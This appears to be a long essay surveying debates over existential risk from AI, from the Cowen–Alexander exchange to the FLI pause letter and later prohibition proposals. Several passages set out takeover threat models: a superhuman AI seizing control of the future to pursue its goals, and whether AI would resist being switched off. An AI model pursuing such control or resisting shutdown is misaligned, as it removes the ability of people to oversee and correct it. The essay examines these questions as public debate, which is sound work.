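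Alexander then questioned the present harm that Acemoglu considered most ominous, the loss of jobs to AI. Acemoglu had cited his own research, which found that firms hire about 1 percent fewer people when they increase their use of AI by 1 percent. But the paper reported no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander expected AI to cause unemployment eventually, but he thought it was odd to dismiss a speculative danger by pointing to one that was still barely visible.

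He accepted that AI was helping China monitor the Uyghurs, but said that electricity helped too, since any general technology makes wrongdoing more efficient. He saw superintelligence as a separate problem because it would be a new kind of actor whose ethics people could only partly control. Hanson and Christiano had discussed the same possibility as a principal-agent problem.

Alexander wrote that the article contained no argument against fearing superintelligence. That was a little unfair, because Acemoglu had written that almost all progress in AI concerned narrow tasks and that existing systems did nothing close to true reasoning. If he was right, superintelligence might be far away, and there would be less reason to worry about it in 2021. Alexander quoted the passage but did not answer it.

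Some readers suggested a better version of Acemoglu's case, in which the public has only so much attention for AI, so worry about the distant future leaves less for present harms. Alexander replied the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* (2021). He pointed out that nobody tells people to stop worrying about nuclear war because there is a civil war in Ethiopia. He argued that concern about one cause often increases concern about closely related ones, since someone who hears about police brutality may also become more concerned about police faking evidence, and that unrelated causes hardly compete. He could not see why present and future AI should be almost the only pair of worries that compete.

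Alexander took the argument about money more seriously but thought Acemoglu had misunderstood the donors. If the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risk, gave up on AI, it would probably move its money to work on pandemics or nuclear war, not unemployment. This is a good reason to doubt that Acemoglu's article could redirect that money. Alexander's case about attention is weaker, because it rests on which arguments sound strange and he did not measure how newspapers or politicians divide their time.

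Acemoglu has since changed his mind about what AI can do. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that anyone who still thought AI was a "stochastic parrot", a machine that just repeats patterns in language, had their head in the sand. He praised its progress in coding and mathematical proofs, but still thought people should worry about losing their jobs.

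## Cowen's radical uncertainty and the replies, March 2023

While Acemoglu told people to stop worrying about superintelligence, Cowen mostly avoided the subject until 2023. In a talk at the University of St Andrews in December 2022, he mentioned the fear that AI might "pulp us into paperclips". He said it was an interesting historical question how effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, had come to mix this fear up with fighting malaria. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) quotes the remark and takes it as a sign that he was sceptical.

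On 27 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cowen gave his own view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on Marginal Revolution. The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted it on 4 May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*.

### Cowen's argument

Cowen began by saying that most living Americans have always been fairly safe in a country that dominates much of the world, and have never had their lives upset by a truly radical technology. He thought AI was about to upset their lives, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end their country's dominance and the safety it provided.

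Cowen compared AI to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He argued that anyone who could run history again would still want the press. He expected AI to do a lot of harm, but considerably more good.

His argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. People could not do it for fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, although they can make imperfect predictions about the short term.
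2. Every specific scenario is therefore unlikely. Extinction is a distant possibility, but so is any other future that someone might describe.
3. Catastrophe is easier to describe than success. Anyone can say "boom", while it is hard to explain how a transformed society would hold together. The longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they get, and the more they believe they can predict it.
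4. There is no "ongoing stasis" to preserve. The calm period is ending whatever anyone does about AI.
5. AI brings benefits, and a rival may build it anyway. It could make intelligence widely available and help with other existential risks, and Cowen saw no case for waiting until China had built its own version.

Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answered that we will face radical uncertainty anyway, so the only question is whether we get something in return. He thought we should "take the plunge", and asked what kind of civilisation lacks the confidence to deal with more intelligence.

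Caplan had given hostile AI a microscopic probability in the 2017 quarrel, but Cowen gave no number and recommended "radical agnosticism". He did not think he should argue with the pessimists on their own terms, especially when they produced nine-part arguments built on old LessWrong posts. He still supported alignment work and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

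Cowen's agnosticism had limits, since he was confident that the good from AI would outweigh the bad. He could defend part of that claim as a short-term prediction, but judging the overall balance also requires some view of the long term.

### Mowshowitz and Smith reply

Mowshowitz answered before Alexander did. He quoted Cowen's post in full and replied passage by passage, agreeing with parts of it. He thought almost every technology from the wheel to the computer had been good, and he wanted less regulation and faster economic growth. He accepted the direct risks of GPT-4 and said he had no hope of preventing GPT-5. But he did not think a mind faster and more intelligent than ours was just another tool.

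Mowshowitz doubted that the effects of fire had been so unpredictable. Nobody could have foreseen the details, but he thought someone might have predicted that humans would harness more of nature, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. In the version of the Prometheus myth he learned, the gods denied people fire because they foresaw that people would use it to displace the gods.

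Mowshowitz's prediction about AI was equally broad. He expected that if people built something that was more intelligent than themselves, thought faster and could copy itself, somebody would give it an ambitious goal. The most reliable way to achieve most such goals, he argued, is to take control of the future, so it would do so if it could. He thought many different sequences of events led to this outcome, so showing that one was unlikely would not make him much less worried.

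He also argued that agnosticism supports pessimism. If we know nothing about what a superhuman system would want, we should consider all the minds that could exist and all the ways they might rearrange matter. Most of the results would contain little that people care about. He wrote that Earth suits us because humans have been using their intelligence to reshape it without any intelligent opposition.

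This argument assumes that ignorance about AI is like drawing at random from all possible minds, but engineers do not choose minds that way. A system trained on human writing comes from a small part of that range, and Aaronson and Miller were already disputing whether minds from that part have decent goals.

Mowshowitz's reply to Cowen's claim that catastrophe is easier to describe was weaker. He said he almost never heard anyone rely on the idea that destruction is easier than creation. But Cowen was describing a bias, and people can have a bias without mentioning it in their arguments.

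Mowshowitz said he would refuse to board the plane even if he were 90 percent confident that it would land safely. If someone told him that everybody on Earth would eventually have to fly, he would start working on aircraft safety.

Mowshowitz ended his reply by separating five disagreements with Cowen. They differed on the probability of particular takeover scenarios, whether most other outcomes would also be bad, and whether anyone can make useful predictions beyond the short term. They also differed on whether slowing AI down was hopeless and whether recent decades had been as calm as Cowen said. Mowshowitz traced the disagreement about prediction to *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen's book in defence of economic growth. He understood Cowen to argue there that we can do little to shape the distant future except make the world richer.

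One of Cowen's readers observed that an engineer can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to civilisation. Cowen's examples were all about a technology's effects on civilisation, while many of the worries about AI concern what a particular system would do soon after someone switched it on. Another reader thought that radical uncertainty should move everyone towards the middle, making optimists more worried and extreme pessimists like Yudkowsky more hopeful.

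Smith agreed with Cowen's conclusion but not with his history. In a tweet on 28 March, preserved on the link-sharing site upcarta, he called the post "very good" but said that people had been living with radical technological change for over a decade. His May post *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* argued that the internet, smartphones and social media had made the world of his childhood almost unrecognisable. He suggested that people barely notice such changes from one year to the next, perhaps to protect themselves from shock.

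When Smith reposted the essay, after AI had transformed the software industry, he still wasn't sure whether AI or the internet had been the more wrenching change. His objection barely weakens Cowen's case for going ahead, because if radical change started earlier, there is even less calm left to preserve. But it does weaken the claim that Americans are psychologically unprepared for what is coming, because they have already lived through a good deal of radical change.

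### Alexander's charge

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He thought people had made the same mistake about AGI when they assumed it was far away because they had no idea when it would arrive.

Alexander usually tries to state the best version of an argument before he attacks it, but this time he said he was having trouble finding one, and he offered three possibilities. He tested the first two on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

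The first possibility was that things very rarely kill humanity, so we should assume a very low probability unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Alexander replied that there is no record of alien starships, or of AI systems that surpass people. One person could cite a hundred major inventions since farming that have not killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0 percent, while another could cite about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human ancestor replaced a less intelligent one, which suggests about 100 percent. Alexander called this "reference class tennis", the phrase Yudkowsky had used against Hanson, and saw no reason to prefer Cowen's choice of class without an argument for it.

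The second was that extinction is only one of many scenarios. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or they might have died long ago. If someone lists a hundred such stories, extinction seems to have a 1 percent chance, and adding more stories would lower it further. Alexander objected that this treats every story as equally likely and equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than "the aliens' religion requires them to bring us gingerbread every 555 galactic years."

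The third was that anyone who cannot prove a danger must treat its probability as zero. Alexander compared this to doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread that way. A reader of Astral Codex Ten used the name "null hypothesis football" for arguments in which each side assumes it is right until the other proves otherwise.

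Alexander put the probability of human extinction from AI at 33 percent. He complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, 5 to 10 percent or 1 percent, and that Cowen might be using it to avoid defending any of these figures.

Alexander then proposed that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", you should give it 50 percent, and that any other number requires an argument. This rule has the same problem he had found in counting scenarios. Suppose that every bloxor is either greeblic, plim or drovish. Someone who knows nothing about these words would have to give each of the three 50 percent, for a total of 150 percent. The answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and that person has no basis for choosing a division. Alexander said his own 33 percent came from thinking about AI for a long time, so the problem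 does not affect it, but it left him without a neutral number against which to judge Cowen's.

### Cowen's answer and Alexander's

Cowen replied on 30 March in his regular links post, *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He wrote that he was a big fan of Alexander's but that the post was "a gross misrepresentation". He complained that Alexander had ignored several of his points, including the one he called critical, that "this is all happening anyway".

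Cowen gave more reasons for that claim than in his original post. Millions of people liked using these systems, which were cheap to run and had valuable business and military uses. Several institutions already had them. Chatbots did not disgust most people the way human cloning did. Officials in Washington were not panicking about AGI, and Cowen thought reading every LessWrong post on it would not change that. He wanted any discussion to start from these facts, because no long chain of abstract reasoning could change them.

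Cowen also said Alexander had not considered Knightian uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they don't. Cowen did not explain how this helped his case. If nobody can put odds on a catastrophe, nobody can say it is unlikely. One of Mowshowitz's readers pointed out that many people also become more cautious when they don't know the odds.

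A comparison of the two posts supports some of Cowen's complaints better than others:

| Point Cowen said Alexander had missed | In Cowen's original post? | In Alexander's reply? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is coming anyway. | Yes, at length | He quoted only the closing lines about it and answered with a joke. |
| China may build it. | Yes | No |
| History is the right guide. | Yes | He quoted the passage on fire and printing and questioned the choice of cases. |
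| Long arguments about AI drift towards pessimism. | Yes | He quoted the passage but did not answer it. |
| Some uncertainty has no odds. | Yes, as "radical uncertainty" | He assumed that people can always give odds. |
| AI has to advance further before people can make it safer. | No | No |

Cowen had written that Americans designed or tolerated a decentralised society so that it could take plunges like this one. Alexander made a serious objection in the form of a joke, replying that they had designed it to strangle innovation and that AI was the one problem its obstructive regulators might be able to solve. Cowen replied that regulators did obstruct things but were not going to ban GPTs. This was the closest the two came to arguing about whether anyone could slow AI down.

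Alexander responded in a comment and directed readers to it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, where he noted that part of the dispute was about whether he had misunderstood the original post. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander mainly argued that whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether people can stop it, and that opinion in Washington has little bearing on what a superhuman system would do once built.

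Alexander compared AI to climate change. Security officials might care more about competing with China, and China might keep burning coal, but he saw this as a problem to work on, not a reason to give up on the climate. People working on similar problems had made real progress. Mowshowitz liked the comparison but added that the world had been lucky that solar, wind and other clean energy became cheap enough to compete. His point helps Cowen a little, because countries had to give up less than people had feared, and nobody knew in 2023 whether safe AI would be as cheap as unsafe AI.

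Cowen's reply of 30 March did not mention Mowshowitz, who had already discussed almost everything that Cowen accused Alexander of leaving out.

### Was the charge fair?

Alexander introduced his second long quotation from Cowen with the words "Therefore, it'll be fine". It starts with remarks on pessimism and distant possibilities, then skips to "So we should take the plunge", which makes Cowen's recommendation seem to follow from uncertainty alone. In the omitted passage, Cowen says that radical uncertainty still leaves open whether we should stop or slow down, and he raises the example of the plane himself. He then argues that stasis is not available, describes the benefits of AI and brings up China.

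The charge is therefore unfair as a summary of the whole post. Cowen expected a great deal of disruption and thought there was no safe alternative. He did not think that uncertainty made anyone safe. Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, interpreted the post on 28 March as a call for humility, aimed at people who were confidently judging AI to be good or bad.

The charge is much stronger against the step from "nobody can foresee the future" to "extinction is a distant possibility". If there are a hundred specific futures, each with a 1 percent chance, and people die out in thirty of them, the chance of extinction is 30 percent even though each future is unlikely. Cowen's second premise is about individual futures, but extinction could happen in many of them. He needed a reason to think that it happens in few, and Mowshowitz had given reasons to think that it happens in most.

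Cowen's best argument was that long discussions bias people towards pessimism. If they do, the estimates they produce are probably too high. Alexander's 33 percent estimate came from that kind of thinking, so he should have answered the point. But Cowen offered no evidence of how large the bias is. Even if Alexander's estimate were three times too high, the chance of extinction would still be 11 percent.

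### Proceeding or waiting

Even a correct probability of extinction would not have decided whether to take the plunge. Suppose there are only two options, to proceed with AI or to wait. Let *p* be the chance of extinction if people proceed and *q* the chance if they wait. Count extinction as worth 0 and survival after waiting as worth 1. Survival after proceeding is worth 1 + *b*, where *b* is the extra benefit of having AI sooner. Proceeding is better if

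(1 − p)(1 + b) > 1 − q, which simplifies to b > (p − q)/(1 − p)

| Risk if people proceed (*p*) | Risk if people wait (*q*) | Extra benefit needed to justify proceeding (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | Any benefit at all |
| 33% | 32% | 1.5% |
| 33% | 13% | 30% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 33% | 40% | None, because waiting is more dangerous |

The benefit needed to justify proceeding depends mostly on the difference between *p* and *q*, so it can be the same for someone who puts the risk of proceeding at 33 percent and someone who puts it at 2 percent. Someone as pessimistic as Alexander could reasonably want to go ahead if waiting would hardly reduce the risk. Waiting could also be reasonable for someone as calm as Cowen, if it would remove most of a small risk.

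Neither Cowen nor Alexander estimated this difference. Alexander's 33 percent was a forecast that included his guess about whether anyone would slow down, so it was neither *p* nor *q*. Without giving numbers, Cowen offered reasons to think that *q* was not much lower than *p*, and perhaps higher, since others would build AI in the meantime and AI might prevent other disasters. But someone who really had no idea about either risk could not say which was larger.

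In his reply to Cowen, Mowshowitz supposed that the chance of everyone dying might be 50 percent if America built AGI quickly and 75 percent if it let China build it first, though he stressed that he did not endorse these numbers. If they were right, he wrote, perhaps America should go ahead with a heavy heart, but nobody should treat an unknown risk as though it were almost zero.

The benefit *b* is also hard to estimate. Cures that arrive ten years sooner could be worth a lot to someone who mainly cares about people alive today. But if every future generation counts, ten years are a tiny part of what is at stake, and even a small increase in extinction risk would outweigh the earlier cures.

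### The printing press or a new species

Cowen and Alexander disagreed most deeply about whether superhuman AI is comparable to the printing press, but they hardly discussed it. Cowen grouped AI with fire, printing and fossil fuels without defending the choice. Alexander offered the succession of human ancestors as an alternative comparison, but only to show that someone could choose differently.

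The clean record of inventions is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be around to count them if one had killed everyone. The other record may not be one of conquest, because some of those ancestors probably evolved into their successors instead of being wiped out by them. A reader of Astral Codex Ten also denied that greater intelligence usually brings control. Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice, but they could not easily control or destroy all the mice around them. The reader thought human intelligence was different in kind from that of other animals, and saw no evidence that AI would make another such leap.

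A rough calculation shows that the estimated risk depends heavily on whether one compares AI to past inventions or to new species. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one success and one failure to the cases observed. No disasters in 100 inventions gives a risk of 1 in 102, or about 1 percent. Twelve replacements in twelve cases gives 13 in 14, or about 93 percent. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI belongs with the new species gets an overall risk of about 10 percent. Someone who puts that chance at one in three gets about 32 percent, close to Alexander's figure, though he did not reach it this way. Almost all of the risk comes from the chance that AI is like a new species, so arguing about the safety record of inventions does little to change the total.

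Mowshowitz argued that AI differs from every earlier invention because it is itself a source of intelligence, and that the tools in Cowen's examples never chose what to do. Cowen's reply to Alexander did not address this argument.

Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), a blog post published the same day as Cowen's reply, put the question more clearly than either side had. It divides dangerous things into those that can harm people on their own, such as hippos, asteroids, smallpox and human beings, and those that do harm only when someone misuses them, such as knives, opiates and grand pianos. It puts fire, one of Cowen's main examples of a technology, in the first group.

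The post put AI in the same category as knives. Computers had become much better at chess, drawing and conversation without ever objecting when their owners switched them off. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to talk as though it had feelings, the company stopped it. The post argued that if intelligence alone produced dangerous desires, there should have been some resistance by then. This described the systems of early 2023, and readers could watch for such resistance as the systems improved.

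## The argument over pausing AI, from 2023 to 2026

In the week that Cowen and Alexander quarrelled over uncertainty, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its proposal, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), better known as the pause letter, is dated 22 March and reached the press a week later. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major developer. If the developers did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

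FLI encouraged developers to make existing systems safer and more accurate, and did not ask anyone to stop using them. The laboratories and outside experts would spend the pause writing shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check the work. FLI also called for new regulators, oversight of large computing clusters, legal liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

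On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatures. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised FLI on the text, also signed. The letter had leaked early, and some people added false names before FLI could check them. The count eventually passed 31,000.

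A YouGov poll found that 69 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause and 13 percent opposed it. Mowshowitz wanted the pause but thought this result was partly due to the question's wording, which included the statement that over a thousand technology leaders feared "profound risks".

### Two kinds of reason

FLI called for a pause in its open letter because it worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and because machines might outnumber, outsmart and replace people. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz collected dozens of responses. He was glad overall that the letter existed but regretted that it mixed such different concerns. He agreed with the economist Adam Ozimek that a pause would be a terrible way to protect jobs.

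The mixture also affected the standard for resuming development. FLI wanted developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Mowshowitz thought this standard came close to a ban, since no technology with large social effects could meet it. He would instead have required developers to show that a new system could be contained and did not threaten human survival.

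Scott Aaronson had similar doubts. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked for a coherent reason to stop. He wondered whether the same argument would have applied to the printing press, radio and the internet, why FLI had chosen six months instead of six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Mowshowitz replied firmly that the argument about extinction would not have applied to those inventions, but he admitted that some of FLI's other reasons would have. He would resume once robust tests showed that new systems were nowhere near dangerous.

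### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

Yudkowsky thought the letter was a step in the right direction but refused to sign it. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which *Time* published that same week, he wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first ideas to the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, and that researchers would have to succeed on the first attempt because a failure would kill everyone.

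He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track every graphics processor (GPU) sold and shut down the large GPU clusters that companies use for training. They would also limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the limit as training methods became more efficient.

The passage on enforcement attracted the most attention. Yudkowsky wanted governments to be willing to destroy a GPU cluster in an airstrike if a country outside the agreement built one, and to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war. He wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

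On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that this resembled the enforcement of other treaties, where diplomacy and sanctions come long before bombs. Another recalled that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. A third answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. One critic put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 20 percent and called bombing Chinese data centres insane, but accepted that it made sense for someone 99 percent sure of doom.

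That concession was too generous. Someone who is 99 percent sure of doom still needs a reason to think that air strikes would help. If the bombed country fought back and rebuilt its cluster underground, the world would face both a war and the AI. A high risk makes a pause more desirable, but the case for one also depends on whether it would lower the risk and whether anyone could enforce it.

Hanson voted against the letter. According to Mowshowitz, Hanson saw little risk from AGI and noted that only an indefinite pause could "ensure safety". Yudkowsky could have agreed with the second point. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, preferred Yudkowsky's proposal but signed the letter anyway.

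### What six months could do

Cowen led the opposition, and Mowshowitz complained that Cowen was passing on good and bad arguments against the letter alike. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, Cowen (2023) predicted that a delay would accomplish very little but would draw politicians into AI, damage national security and drive talented people out of America's most innovative companies.

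Many people on the other side shared his doubt about the six-month pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2023* (2023), Alexander reported that many people were making fun of the letter because nobody had an argument for why a six-month delay would help. OpenAI, the company most likely to train a larger model in that time, had already said it was not planning to. Alexander suspected that people with different worries had signed because the proposal was vague enough to suit them all.

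Mowshowitz also expected the pause to have little direct effect. A company could use the spare computing power on its current model, keep collecting data and improving its methods, and then train a better GPT-5 six months later. He valued the pause as practice. If laboratories would one day need to stop together, they should find out whether they could while the sacrifice was still small.

Mowshowitz's example was the Alignment Research Center's test of whether GPT-4 might be dangerous. The centre had tested an earlier, less capable version than the one OpenAI released. Less than two weeks after the release, OpenAI added plug-ins that let the model use other software. Mowshowitz thought that if GPT-4 had been dangerous, the test would probably have missed it. He wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on better tests, which would still cost a tiny fraction of what training costs.

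On 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave its own explanation in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*. It said it hoped the companies would stop racing long enough to agree on safer ways to proceed, but conceded that the regulation it wanted would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months. Alexander added a link to an explanation by Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, and pointed readers to it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 273*.

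That autumn, Tegmark told The Guardian that he never expected the letter to stop the companies. He said many executives privately wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race, and that no company could pause alone. This is a better argument than any about what researchers might learn in six months, because it makes the public agreement matter more than the length of the pause.

Chips keep improving during a pause while nobody trains large models, so the first model after a long pause may be a much bigger jump than usual. People call this problem a hardware overhang. If the computing power available for one training run doubles every year, the first run after a six-month pause could be 1.4 times as large as the one the pause prevented, and the first run after a ten-year pause could be about 1,000 times as large. Mowshowitz dismissed the problem for a six-month pause but took it seriously for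 a long one, and he had no easy answer to it.

FLI's reply about foreign rivals has the same limitation. The institute said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but a pause that short was safe mainly because it would change so little. FLI also said its reforms would take longer than six months, and a pause that lasted until they were in place might give rivals the time they needed.

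Cowen also objected to any pause, arguing that people learn how to make AI safe by building it. In *The permanent pause?* (2023), on Marginal Revolution, he asked how anyone could stop progress without also stopping improvements in safety testing. The objection is strong against a pause of many years, since work on GPT-4 might reveal little about far more capable systems, but weak against a pause of six months, because in March 2023 GPT-4 was two weeks old and researchers had barely begun to study it.

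### Could rivals agree?

Cowen also asked how FLI would deal with America's need to stay ahead of hostile powers. Mowshowitz answered that at most four organisations could train anything more powerful than GPT-4 within six months, so an agreement needed very few participants. He also thought training was the easiest stage to control, because it takes a lot of time, money, expertise and specialised equipment, whereas small groups can build on an existing model almost anywhere.

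Mowshowitz objected that Cowen treated agreement as hopeless even though every laboratory might gain from it. An example shows what each of them assumed. Suppose two laboratories each gain 3 a year if both pause and 1 a year if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In any single year this is a prisoner's dilemma, so each does better by racing. But if the first to cheat can expect the other to race from then on, then compared with pausing it gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. It therefore has no expected gain from cheating as long as there is always at least an even chance of another year.

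This supports Mowshowitz only if the laboratories can detect cheating and the cheat cannot win outright. A laboratory that expects one more year of racing to give it a permanent lead has no reason to care about later years. Yudkowsky and FLI argued instead that nobody wins by building an AI that nobody can control. A laboratory that believed this would not want to race even if its rival had stopped. The enforceability of a pause therefore depends partly on whether the people running the laboratories believe that the risk is high.

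An attempt at a pause could also fail and leave things worse, for example if careful developers stopped and careless ones carried on. Let *g* be the number of percentage points by which a successful pause lowers the risk of catastrophe, *h* the number by which a failed one raises it, and *c* the chance of success. Trying lowers the overall risk if

cg > (1 − c)h, which simplifies to c > h/(g + h)

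| Fall in risk if the pause succeeds (*g*) | Rise in risk if it fails (*h*) | Chance of success needed (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 point | More than 9% |
| 10 points | 10 points | More than 50% |
| 1 point | 2 points | More than 67% |
| 0 points | 1 point | No chance is high enough |

An agreement that will probably collapse may still be worth trying if the collapse does little harm. Mowshowitz thought a failed six-month pause would do almost no harm. Cowen expected it to damage national security and give politicians a lasting role in AI, so he needed a much higher chance of success to support a pause.

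### Temporary measures that last

In *The permanent pause?*, Cowen quoted an old Washington saying that nothing is so permanent as the temporary. He asked whether regulation works well even in fields simpler than AI, and whether the signatories trusted Congress with the next debt-ceiling crisis. He thought they had ignored public choice, the branch of economics that studies how politicians and officials respond to their own incentives. He added that even a voluntary pause would attract Congress's attention, and that nobody had said what proof would allow work to resume.

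Mowshowitz conceded much of this. He agreed that regulation has a poor record, though he thought it quite good at slowing things down, and he called the measures needed to enforce a long ban a dystopian nightmare. But he said Cowen was attacking something FLI had not proposed, since the companies would pause voluntarily, without a government programme. He was only partly right, because FLI also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused, and Cowen was entitled to ask how such a moratorium would end.

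The historical examples could support either side. FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for continuing them. The research resumed and biotechnology flourished. But FLI's letter also listed human cloning and changes to the human germline, the DNA that people pass on to their children, as technologies that society had paused. Most countries still forbid both, so anyone worried that a temporary pause would become permanent could have cited them too.

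Alexander took this worry seriously in *Links For April 2023*. He wrote that people concerned about AI had always expected politicians to ignore them until some disaster happened, but the release of GPT-4 had been enough to change that. He now feared that the public might go too far and ban AI forever, as he thought it had partly done with nuclear power, supersonic flight and genetic engineering. Ideally, he wanted ten or twenty years of very slow progress, with a lot of money put into alignment. "But eventually, we would take the plunge," he wrote, using the phrase he had criticised Cowen for a few weeks earlier.

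Alexander and Cowen agreed that people should build advanced AI eventually. Alexander wanted to do the safety work first, while Cowen doubted that a political system able to enforce a delay would ever lift it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another writer on AI, opposed the letter but did not side with Cowen. He feared that calling for a pause so early would make people ignore later warnings. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he compared "shut it all down" and "just go for it" to the two loudest camps during the Covid pandemic, those who wanted to lock down forever and those who wanted to let the virus spread. He preferred a crash programme for alignment, modelled on the American effort to produce vaccines quickly. This avoids the problem of enforcement, but it works only if money can speed up alignment research faster than competition speeds up AI.

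### Alarm and the security agencies

In April 2023, Cowen argued that people who warn about AI catastrophe make it more likely by their own standards. He quoted LessWrong writers who thought their community's ideas had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three leading laboratories. Anthropic, which had presented itself as the safety-minded one, was raising $5 billion to compete with OpenAI.

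In Marginal Revolution (2023), Cowen predicted that the more people talked about doom, the more influence over AI they would hand to defence and intelligence officials, who would want to beat China. He compared the issue to Social Security, on which American voters trust the Democrats more, so any mention of it helps the Democrats even if a Republican has the better argument. He thought the national security establishment "owns" existential risk and threats from foreign powers in the same way. Cowen suggested that the pessimists would do better to concentrate on copyright and libel.

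A reader of Yudkowsky's article instead wanted national security officials to worry more about AI, because only governments could limit the total computing power used for training. Cowen and the reader both expected alarm to bring these officials in, but they disagreed about what the officials would then do. Cowen's evidence from the founding of the laboratories does not settle this, since it shows how some engineers and investors reacted to warnings, not how officials would. A general who hears that AI could kill everyone might want to build it first or might want a treaty, and governments have reacted to nuclear weapons in both ways.

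### The debate of September 2023

By September, supporters of a pause had moved on to more detailed plans. *Debate series* announced a series of essays organised by the Effective Altruism Forum, starting on 16 September. David Manheim would explain what a pause might include and how it could work, Nora Belrose would describe its dangers, and Thomas Larsen would propose a specific policy. Another author would post each day after that, and many of the contributors would comment on each other's essays.

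The pause they discussed would ban training the largest models but still allow developers to build smaller ones. Governments would enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and pressure other countries by refusing to sell them these chips. The participants disagreed about whether the pause could work, whether it would do more good than harm, and when governments should start and end it.

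Belrose's concern was partly about enforcement. She thought a lasting ban would need a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she also considered an existential catastrophe. Matthew Barnett similarly expected an indefinite pause to fail in the long run without a worldwide police state. He also gave an example of the kind of drift Cowen feared, Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident.

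Improving technology makes the problem worse. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed to train a given model every year. After ten years, someone could train it with about a thousandth of the original amount. A limit that once affected four companies would then have to cover thousands of ordinary businesses, and inspectors would have to watch them all. Yudkowsky's proposal to lower the limit over time accounts for the falling computing requirements but doesn't solve the problem of inspecting so many businesses.

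Supporters of a long delay could answer with Nick Bostrom's argument from two decades earlier that, on a utilitarian view, a delay of over ten million years could be worth it if it cut existential risk by one percentage point. If civilisation could last a billion years, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1 percent of its future, the same expected loss as one percentage point of existential risk.

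The calculation assumes that waiting is safe, but Alexander put the chance that people would end up dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century at over 50 percent if they never got AI. If the risk is the same each year, a 50 percent chance over a century comes to about 7 percent in the first ten years and 13 percent in the first twenty. These figures include economic and political decline as well as extinction, so they are not directly comparable with his 33 percent chance of extinction from AI. He also wanted to go slowly with AI, not do without it. Still, his numbers suggest that his ten- or twenty-year delay would need to reduce the danger from AI by a good deal to be worthwhile, and they explain why he opposed a permanent ban.

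### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's later proposals dropped the six-month limit. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in September 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and strong public support. The institute lists more than 134,000 signatures for the statement, about four times as many as the pause letter received.

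The statement answers Aaronson's question about when to resume, and it targets systems far beyond human ability instead of the next commercial model. It also avoids the complaint that six months would achieve nothing. But a prohibition with no fixed end makes Cowen's question about proof more pressing, because somebody has to decide when scientists agree and how much public support is enough. A small group of determined opponents might be able to deny for decades that there was a consensus.

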